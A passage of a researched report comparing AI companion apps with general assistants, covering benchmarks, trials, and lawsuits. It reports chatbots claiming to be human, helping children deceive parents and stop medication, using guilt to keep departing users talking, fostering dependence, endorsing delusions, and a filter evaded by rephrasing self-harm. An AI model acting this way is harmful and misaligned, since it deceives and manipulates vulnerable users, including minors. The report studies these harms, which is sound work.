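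According to Common Sense Media, companions routinely claimed to be real and to have feelings and consciousness, despite the apps' disclaimers. In the ParentsTogether Action transcripts, a character described as an autism therapist falsely told a 13-year-old that it was a real person with years of training. Earlier, it had praised her plan to deceive her parents and visit a 19-year-old man she had met online. When it asked her age, Character.AI's filter stopped her from typing it.

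General assistants more often leave a user's mistake uncorrected than lie outright. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 general models on 969 opening messages. About a third came unedited from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT, and the rest were rewritten from such messages. A Claude model checked each reply against a list of faults, including failing to mention being an AI when the user seems to be treating the chatbot as a person. Across all models, replies failed 63% of the checks for this fault. Even Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which had the lowest overall failure rates, failed more than half.

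The 63% can't be compared with any figure for Character.AI. Huang and colleagues built their checks from messages that at least one of three older models had already failed on, so the rate in everyday conversation must be far lower. Not mentioning that it is an AI is also a smaller fault for a model than inventing professional training. Still, newer models have improved less on disclosure than on any of the benchmark's other eight faults, and Claude Opus 5.5 did 16.3 percentage points worse on disclosure than Claude Opus 4.7.

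### Secrecy and isolation from other people

Several Character.AI characters helped the invented children deceive their parents. One, a *Star Wars* heroine, encouraged a 13-year-old to stop taking prescribed antidepressants and coached her on hiding it. Another, Your Homework Helper, offered help with essays and exams. It refused to buy alcohol for a 14-year-old, but agreed to text him at dinner time and, at his suggestion, to pose as a school friend so that his parents wouldn't worry.

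Replika's failures in this area are less overt. For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze set Replika to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend and used a Google model to play nine users, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. They collected 1,674 exchanges, mostly in 25 scenarios chosen to be risky. GPT-5 labeled 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful. It classed 90.9% as supporting or mirroring the user, and only 1.4% as refusing or setting a boundary.

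The rate of harm varied widely by scenario, at 48.6% in risky sexual role-play but only 2.1% in sexual role-play about consent. When a depressed user talked of withdrawing from other people, 46.9% of replies were harmful, though that figure is based on only about 30 exchanges. One reply told the user, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." GPT-5's safety labels agreed with human ones 86.8% of the time, which is decent for this kind of judgement but leaves room for error when most replies are harmless. Juneja and Lomidze didn't run the scenarios on a general assistant, so we can't tell how much of the mirroring is specific to companions.

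The nearest equivalent for assistants is *INTIMA*, a benchmark by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025). They read 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional relationships with chatbots, mostly by ChatGPT users, and turned the patterns they found into 368 messages, such as one thanking the chatbot for being the only one who understands the user. The researchers sent each message once to four general models and had a fifth model rate whether the reply encouraged companionship or set limits. All four encouraged companionship more than they set limits. But the rarest of the traits that encourage companionship was presenting the chatbot as better than human company, which is the trait closest to Replika's reply above. It was usually mild when it appeared.

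Kaffee and colleagues also conclude that models set fewer boundaries as users become more vulnerable, but their results are more mixed than that. On the *AI-Companionship Leaderboard*, where higher scores mean more encouragement of companionship, Claude Sonnet scored 72.0 on messages about love and friendship and 91.7 on messages from users who disclosed personal difficulties. The score for OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 84.9 to 53.6. The models are also old, though the 2026 version of the benchmark added GPT-5-mini, which set firmer limits than its predecessor. Kaffee and colleagues note that users complained it was colder.

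Testing whether an assistant keeps personal boundaries takes more than one message. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude model to play four adults who began with ordinary requests, then grew steadily more attached over up to 12 turns. For comparison, the same adults stayed businesslike in other conversations. The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight general models and scored each reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the attachment).

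The two Claude models resisted best, averaging 0.14 and 0.26 across all conversations. The two GPT-5 models scored about 0.4, and the Gemini and Grok models scored between 0.80 and 0.99. When the simulated users applied every kind of pressure at once, the Claude models' average never reached 2 on any measure of attachment within 12 turns. The other six models typically reached 2 on at least one measure by the seventh turn. When one user had begun handing over decisions, Grok 4.1 Fast told them to "come to me first", saying this would save the time spent on other people's opinions.

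The main judge was also a Claude model, which raises a concern about favouritism. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order but gave them much closer scores. Its highest average was 2.4 times its lowest, compared with 7.1 times for Claude. The two judges' scores also conflicted on whether some kinds of pressure made particular models better or worse. Singh and colleagues therefore trust the ranking but not the size of the gaps, which seems right.

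### When the user tries to leave

The best-measured boundary failure is how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), GPT-4o chatted with each of six apps 200 times. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said it was leaving, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They counted a reply as manipulative if it used guilt, pressure, a teasing hint of something to come or a refusal to let the user go, or if it ignored the goodbye.

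| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish, and including it lowers the figure to about 31%. The researchers scripted the goodbyes, although the abstract calls them "real". Some of the most common manipulative replies were like "You're leaving already?", which many people would accept from a friend. About one in eight manipulative replies described physically restraining the user, such as by grabbing their arm.

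Real users often leave without saying goodbye. In the conversation records that De Freitas and colleagues examined, between 11.5% and 23.2% of chats contained a farewell, but the share was more than half in the longest chats. Users who say goodbye to an app are therefore disproportionately its most engaged.

Manipulative farewells keep users talking, at least briefly. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or a manipulative one. The polite group stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 further messages. Those told that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Curiosity and anger explained part of the extra engagement, but enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. Researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative farewell, and in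 about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving.

Companions can cross boundaries more seriously in longer relationships. One of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study had a companion that threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited largely through online communities and contacted people who had posted about their relationships, so the case doesn't show how often this happens. The Character.AI characters also sent the invented children notifications and emails after they had closed the conversation. One of these characters, Your Homework Helper, messaged about jokes.

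De Freitas and colleagues tested no general assistant. The figure people usually cite for assistants comes from a benchmark that defines "user retention" as fostering a sense of friendship in ways untrue to a chatbot's nature. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found this prevalent in all 14 models tested, and in 97% of conversations with Meta's Llama 3 70B. The benchmark doesn't test how models respond to a user who is trying to leave, and the models are several generations old. Huang and colleagues have newer data on attempts to prolong a conversation or bring users back, but they too measured only replies within a chat. Whether a current assistant would plead with a departing user remains largely untested.

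### Which failures need a persona

Some of these failures require the chatbot to play someone with a job, a body or a life to lose. Otherwise it couldn't court a pupil as her art teacher or threaten to kill itself over a break-up. Characters on persona platforms already have these attributes, while a general assistant would first have to abandon its own description of itself.

Assistants can fail in milder ways without an assigned persona. They flatter users, offer themselves as a substitute for friends and fail to correct users' mistaken beliefs about them. They can also acquire something like a persona during a conversation. By the tenth turn of one conversation in Singh and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash was telling a lonely widower that he was never "gone" from its perspective and had become a permanent part of its understanding. Nobody had told it to play a companion, but the user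 introduced the relationship gradually and the model went along with each step.

A persona doesn't make the failures inevitable either. Flourish, which is marketed as a companion for well-being, never tried to keep a departing user in the study. Its maker is registered as a public benefit corporation, and at the time the app had no adverts or premium extras. The other five apps earned money from adverts, subscriptions or purchases, which gives their makers a reason to keep people talking. This fits the idea that the business behind a companion matters more than companionship itself. But Flourish was the only such app in the study, and it was built around mental health, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the business model from that of other differences.

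General assistants have changed quickly too. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Grok's failure rate fell in 19 months from 67.3% (Grok 3), the highest of all 26 models, to 13.8% (Grok 4.7), the lowest. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6% of checks and GPT-6 Astra 19.2%. Grok 4.7 also did best on a set of longer conversations that the researchers had never published, so xAI can't simply have trained it on the test. Grok's poor results in *CoMPASS* came from earlier versions. xAI evidently reduced these faults while still selling a general assistant, and the speed of the change suggests that earlier versions crossed boundaries because of how xAI built them.

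### The defence from fiction

Companies that sell role-play can make a serious argument that auditors mistake fiction for harm when they mark a pirate character's threats as harmful. Fiction is full of seducers, abusers and killers, and a villain who respected everyone's boundaries would be useless in a story. Character.AI presents itself as a place to tell stories through "interactive entertainment".

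The reply is persuasive for part of the evidence. ParentsTogether Action counted a swordsman from the pirate series *One Piece* who said he would use a weapon to stop a girl's parents from taking her away, which is roughly what such a character would say. The reply is stronger for adults, because the design code behind *EUDAIMONIA* lets an informed adult set aside any of its rules, for instance by asking for role-play.

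The argument that these conversations are fiction works much less well for minors. A 13-year-old who reads about a predatory teacher is following someone else's story, but on Character.AI the teacher pursues her and adapts to what she says. Sexual role-play with a child is unacceptable even when the adult is imaginary. The argument also depends on the child knowing that the characters are fictional, and some of them denied it when a child asked directly. Their advice often applied to life outside the story as well. For example, as far as the platform could tell, the antidepressants that the *Star Wars* character discussed belonged to a real girl with real parents.

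For a user in crisis, age matters less, because they have usually stopped experiencing the story as fiction. After the same 13-year-old persona described being sad all the time and struggling to get out of bed, another *One Piece* character told her that she would waste her life. A person running a role-playing game would be expected to stop there and ask whether the player was all right. Character.AI can also interrupt a story. When the persona told an Eeyore character that she scratched herself, the platform blocked the message and offered a helpline. She rephrased it using a slang term for self-harm, and Eeyore replied that it sounded nice.

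## Where do harmful attachments form, and what produces them?

People form harmful attachments to both persona products and general assistants, and many of those attached to ChatGPT had not been looking for a companion. In one large randomised trial, a model that acted as if it wanted a relationship made people more attached to it within a month, but didn't measurably change their wellbeing. No trial appears to have randomly assigned people to either a companion app or a general assistant, so the comparison has to rest on separate studies of each and on trials that changed how a single model behaved.

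### Where people describe these bonds

In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health written on Replika's Reddit forum between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 218 described bad or potentially harmful experiences and 144 described good ones, with some overlap. Some users kept going back to Replika although it was making them unhappy, which the researchers call emotional dependence. It resembled an unhealthy human relationship more than a phone habit, because Replika seemed to users to have needs and moods, and they felt a duty to look after it and tried to do so.

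ChatGPT is by far the most common partner on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for AI relationships of every kind. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a Claude model to classify 1,506 of the community's top-ranked posts. ChatGPT or another OpenAI system featured in 36.7% of posts, Claude in 3.5%, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. Many posts named no product, and OpenAI's share of the products named was about two-thirds.

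Users explained how the relationship had started in only one post in six. It had developed unintentionally in 10.2% of all posts, most often out of work or other practical tasks, and the user had deliberately sought a companion in 6.5%. One member described collaborating with ChatGPT on poetry and creative projects for months before the relationship became romantic.

These counts are an imperfect measure of where attachments form. Replika users are probably absent from this forum partly because they have their own. When a second model repeated the classification, its labels agreed only moderately with the first model's. Posts also don't always describe the writer's own relationship with a chatbot. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight companion communities and found that only 45% did, even though the search terms favoured such posts.

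However, a survey of the public found a similar pattern. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults about their AI use before running a trial with them. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used a general assistant for this, and 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

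Persona products also have many users who don't want a companion. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of the 331 people in the second survey who still used chatbots, 42.3% described theirs as a supportive companion and 40.5% as a tool, assistant or system.

ChatGPT has so many users that it could produce most of the attachments even if very few of its users become attached. None of these studies gives the chance that a particular user will form a harmful bond, and that chance could still be much higher on Replika.

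### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested whether the way people talk to an assistant affects how attached they become. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups that used ChatGPT for 28 days. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more engaging one. Within each mode, some discussed personal matters, some impersonal ones, and others whatever they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

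In the first version of the paper, voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, though the advantage was smaller among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. The later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of voice or conversation type on any of the four outcomes.

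In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. But the researchers didn't assign usage time, so some participants may have talked to ChatGPT more because they were becoming lonelier. Every group also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a month with ChatGPT is better or worse than a month without it.

### A trial that varied the dose

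Kirk and colleagues did find effects on attachment. They trained a *steering vector* for Llama-3.1-70B, a general model from Meta that anyone can download. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to these as the model writes, to push its replies in a chosen direction. Adding this vector made the model joke, express emotions, claim experiences it had never had and show a growing interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

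The dose was a multiplier on the vector, from −1 to +1, and at zero the model behaved as usual. This change to the model's internal workings is harder for a participant to override in conversation than a system prompt asking for the same behaviour. In a preliminary test, 297 people confirmed that replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence.

In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned the 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional and personal topics or British policy debates, and whether the model had access to their earlier chats. The table gives differences in points on scales from 0 to 100.

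| Outcome | Relationship-seeking model, compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics, compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

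People who had the relationship-seeking model were also 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended. The model's manner did more than the topic to make it feel like a friend, but the topic did more to make people rely on it. Someone who takes their troubles to a plain-spoken assistant could therefore come to depend on it even if it has no persona.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1, where the model's emotional displays may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking over time. The median 2025 model behaved like Llama at a dose of about +0.28, which is closer to +0.5 than to zero. Persona products may attract people who like a stronger dose, so attachment among their users could peak at a different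 dose.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding models, but by the twentieth session the difference was four points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased in every group over the month, and it increased faster with the relationship-seeking models. Much of that increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

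Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as liking the model less over time while wanting it more, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when people also discuss emotional topics. These cases are trends in questionnaire answers over four weeks, which don't establish that anyone is addicted.

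The attachment brought no lasting benefit and little measurable harm. Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood immediately after a chat, though this effect shrank over the weeks, and they had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing after a month. Participants who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. People in a separate study who talked to the model only once scored about the same as the emotional-topics group, which suggests that the political conversations helped more than the emotional ones hurt. This inference is tentative because people weren't randomly assigned between the two studies.

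### What might produce the bond

**Constant availability** is common to both kinds of product. Scientific American quotes Laestadius as saying that having one's feelings validated 24 hours a day carries "an incredible risk of dependency". *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which draws on people's own accounts of addiction, quotes a user who had struggled with self-esteem and enjoyed "having someone there for me 24/7". But users also describe availability as a benefit, as they did in 11.9% of the posts in *My Boyfriend is AI*. None of these trials isolated the effect of availability, for example by closing a chatbot at night. Persona products can also send messages from the character while the user is away, and these may be harder to ignore than a chatbot that is only available.

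The evidence that **memory** produces attachment is weaker than companion users' concern for it would suggest. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants easily noticed when the model remembered them, yet memory had mostly null effects. It made them see the model as slightly more of a friend, by 3.0 points. Relationship-seeking models even seemed more personalised to people whose chats they couldn't remember. Over years, though, memory may have an effect that a month-long trial can't detect, because it keeps a particular companion recognisable. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI was distraught after a glitch deleted a long conversation and all of her companion's memory with it. Persona products and general assistants both now offer memory.

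**Mirrored disclosure** means that the chatbot confides in the user, who confides in return. Replika shared its supposed worries and hopes, which Laestadius and colleagues think helped convince users that it needed them. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, the users who donated their companion chats expressed dependence after they had disclosed a problem and received support. That order suggests that disclosure contributes to dependence, but people disclose most when they are struggling, and they might have sounded dependent then anyway. In the Character.AI survey, people who had disclosed more at the start did not go on to use chatbots more intensively or more for companionship a year later. Mirrored disclosure occurs mainly in persona products, because an assistant that describes itself accurately has no childhood or heartbreak to share, though users can ask ChatGPT to play a character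 who has.

Among the possible causes of harmful attachment, **warmth** has the best experimental support, which comes from the dose trial. However, its steering vector combined warmth with humour, self-disclosure and invented experience, so the trial can't separate their effects. Companies build warmth into both persona products and general assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, had a reputation for it.

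**Agreement** is also common to both, and one trial separated it from warmth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI at all. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, so the only intended difference was how they responded to the user's opinions.

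By the end, people with the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The likely reason is that they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives. This feeling grew even though the AI had no memory of earlier conversations.

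Of the 2026 trials, this one comes closest to comparing a companion's style with an assistant's. Its agreeable version was a general chatbot that gave advice, with no romantic role-play. When 500 other people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mostly because they found it easy to talk to and felt understood.

### Do companions make people lonely, or attract lonely people?

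Someone without close friends has a reason to try a companion app. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* suggests that lonely users may approach companions as safe, always-available substitutes for human contact, while others come for novelty or entertainment. If so, a companion app's users would be lonelier than average even if the app had no effect on them.

Surveys that follow people over time help show whether chatbot use causes isolation or results from it, but they don't settle the question. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about 12 months. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing. Spending less time with other people in person statistically accounted for most of that association. But the researchers measured time with other people only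 in the second survey, along with later chatbot use. The results therefore can't distinguish users who saw friends less because of the chatbot from those who lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI. According to 404 Media, a separate study that checked in with more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year also linked higher chatbot use with more loneliness.

Random assignment addresses this problem because it should spread lonely people roughly evenly across groups. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. A month later, the word games had proved more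 habit-forming than the companion.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) reports a similar result among first-year university students. For two weeks, each of 296 students messaged a supportive chatbot called Sam, messaged another first-year student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who messaged another student became less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were less likely to return it. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people also need the chance to support someone else. Replika's users may have felt they had that chance when they looked after an app that seemed to need them.

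So at least part of the link between companions and loneliness probably comes from who chooses to use them. The trials can't show that this explains the whole link, because they lasted only weeks, most prescribed short daily chats, and their participants hadn't sought out a companion. Someone who talks to a chosen character for hours every night may respond differently.

There is now some evidence that ordinary use of general assistants makes people lonelier. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the sites with a browser extension. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Both effects were small, but the difference in loneliness persisted two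 weeks after the ban ended.

Most of these participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so attachment is unlikely to be the main explanation. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from ChatGPT, so an assistant can apparently displace a little human contact just by answering everyday questions, such as ones about recipes. The people who used it most each day didn't benefit most from stopping, which counts somewhat against the idea that hours of use drive loneliness. A larger share of the one-day group (26%) than of the two-week group (14%) dropped out of the trial, and all participants had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

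### Who benefits

Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI report far more good than harm. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found a clear net benefit in 25.4% of posts and a clear net harm in 3.0%. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12.2%, emotional dependency in 9.5% and avoidance of real relationships in 4.3%. On Replika's forum, Laestadius and colleagues found more bad experiences than good. Much of this difference must come from the sampling, because Pataranutaporn's team read the most popular posts in a community that welcomes happy stories, while Laestadius's team searched for words such as "depressed" and "suicidal".

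Isolated people may have the most to gain from AI companions. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that people who used AI for companionship were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. Among those users, however, the ones who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. The survey measured people only once, so it can't show that AI relieved anyone's loneliness. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the UBC trial, also thinks companions could be more valuable to isolated older adults than to students surrounded by potential friends.

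The clearest experimental benefit comes from Flourish, the well-being app that, in the farewell study, never tried to keep users from leaving. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial in which American students who used the app became less lonely. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, holds brief conversations and recommends coping strategies from research on well-being. Sunnie is very different from a romantic partner, so the trial is better evidence of what a companion could be than of Replika's effects.

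### When the company changes the product

A companion can change or disappear because of a business decision, and users of both kinds of product have reacted with grief. Laestadius and colleagues studied Replika posts written up to April 2021 and found users distressed by altered features. In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play. Users described partners who had turned cold overnight, and moderators of the Replika forum posted suicide-prevention resources. Luka restored the feature to existing users the following month.

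ChatGPT users went through something similar in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5," wrote one member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and another member applied for 13-hour shifts to afford the subscription. About 17% of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected dealt with updates and loss, though they stopped collecting that same month, when feelings were strongest. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

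Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, after first limiting their daily chat time. None of the studies above covers how those teenagers fared. Such research would be most useful for this group, since some had presumably come to rely on a character and lost it within weeks.

Grief of this kind proves that a bond was strong, but not that it was doing harm before the company broke it, since people also grieve for good friends. The ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks managed without it and were slightly less lonely, but most of them had been using it for work, and they knew they would get it back.

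## What do the deaths and lawsuits show about cause?

No court is known to have found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Moen (2026), who compiled *ai chatbot lawsuits* for the app maker Veisund, checked the court records up to 25 October 2026 and found only settlements and unproven allegations. No verdict is known to have followed by early December. The lawsuits contain some of the best evidence on how a chatbot might contribute to a death, because they quote conversations that people had shortly before they died. But they are almost no help in estimating how often this happens on either kind of product.

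### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, the company's two founders, and Google in October 2024, after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out her allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), its ruling on whether the case could go ahead.

According to Garcia, Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. One of them, Daenerys Targaryen, said she loved him and asked him not to take an interest in other women. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without her. He became withdrawn and left his basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He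 found it five days later and told Daenerys that he could come home to her right away. The character urged him to, and moments later he fatally injured himself.

If these allegations are accurate, the persona set an affectionate tone and also supplied a romantic story in which the boy's last message, an announcement of his death, could pass for a lover's return. A general assistant in its default mode would not have played a partner he could come home to, although it might well have missed the hint too.

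Character Technologies defended itself mainly on free-speech grounds. Courthouse News reports that its lawyers compared the case to failed attempts to blame suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference; the First Amendment bars such claims," one of them wrote. The company also argued that product-liability law did not apply because its app was a service, and that it had no special relationship with Setzer that created a duty to protect him. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app.

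In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling is not evidence that Character.AI caused the death. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared the output to video games and social media, which the law protects, but had not explained how they were alike. She treated the app as a product only for claims that arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas or expressions in it.

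The alleged defects were a failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters programmed with human mannerisms such as stuttering. The mannerisms belong to the persona and the rest to the product layer. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. The age check illustrates the difficulty with this causal claim. The app was rated 12 and over and the boy was 14, so checking his age would have protected him only if the company had also kept teenagers out or given them a different product.

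Goldman, a law professor, argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that there is no real line between an app's defects and its expression, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. This is persuasive for mannerisms such as a stutter, which is both a design choice and part of what the character expresses, but less so for a reporting button, which a company can add without changing any conversation.

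Conway also allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because the underlying model had allegedly originated there. Goldman worries that this reasoning could apply to any company whose model others build into their products. A trial on that claim might have examined whether the fault lay in the model before anyone gave it a character, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Garcia ended the case in October in a way that prevents her from bringing it again. The settlement terms aren't on the court's docket.

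Moen found that families in Texas, Colorado and New York ended their suits against the same companies that month. The New York family's agreement was part of a "global settlement" with many claimants. The settlements announced in January covered various injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's page on the Colorado case, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025).

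### What became of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. The bankruptcy doesn't show that Character.AI was more dangerous than ChatGPT or Gemini, whose owners can afford far more litigation.

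Character.AI's bankruptcy has drawn attention to the user data it holds. State attorneys general told the court that the company had more than 20 million monthly users (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They also cited a complaint in which Kentucky said, based on the company's own records, that it had more than 21.6 million American accounts. About 2.1 million of those accounts belong to minors, according to the attorneys general (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). By late November, attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia had opposed the sale of user data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, 2026).

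Their objection concerns a boundary failure as well as privacy. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes a character that posed as a therapist during testing by two consumer groups. The character said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," a promise the company could not keep.

On 2 December the company named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, would buy the app, the brand and the AI models for more than $32 million. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), from The News International, puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

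The buyer intends to keep the platform running, so existing users would keep their characters and chat histories. The company says under-18s' accounts and data will not transfer. The court still has to approve the sales. A hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

### The cases against general assistants

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. *California litigation over chatbot safety*, from MLex, lists their claims as defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and unfair competition. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before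 he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. The two sides could both be right about the messages, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still do harm in its other replies.

In February 2026 the Superior Court of California grouped this case with 11 others for joint management as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Raines had opposed the move. A memorandum from lawyers for seven of the other plaintiffs describes the first eight cases, which all concern GPT-4o and harms from April 2025 onwards. Five are about people who died, aged 16 to 48, and three are about people who survived what they call AI-related delusions.

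GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for most of the period, so most people harmed while using ChatGPT would have been using it. The concentration of cases on that model is therefore only weak evidence that something about GPT-4o was to blame, and not general assistants as such. The start date is also suggestive, but it fits more than one cause, because in April 2025 OpenAI both expanded ChatGPT's memory and released an update to GPT-4o that it soon withdrew for being too flattering.

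Agreement with delusions is much more prominent in the ChatGPT cases than in the Character.AI suits. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. ChatGPT allegedly endorsed his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

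In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more cases in which, by its account, the users had not been looking for a companion. One plaintiff wanted to communicate with someone who had died, and another wanted a reliable source of information. Both say ChatGPT's manipulation led to psychosis, from which they are recovering. The third case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no known history of mental illness. His family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

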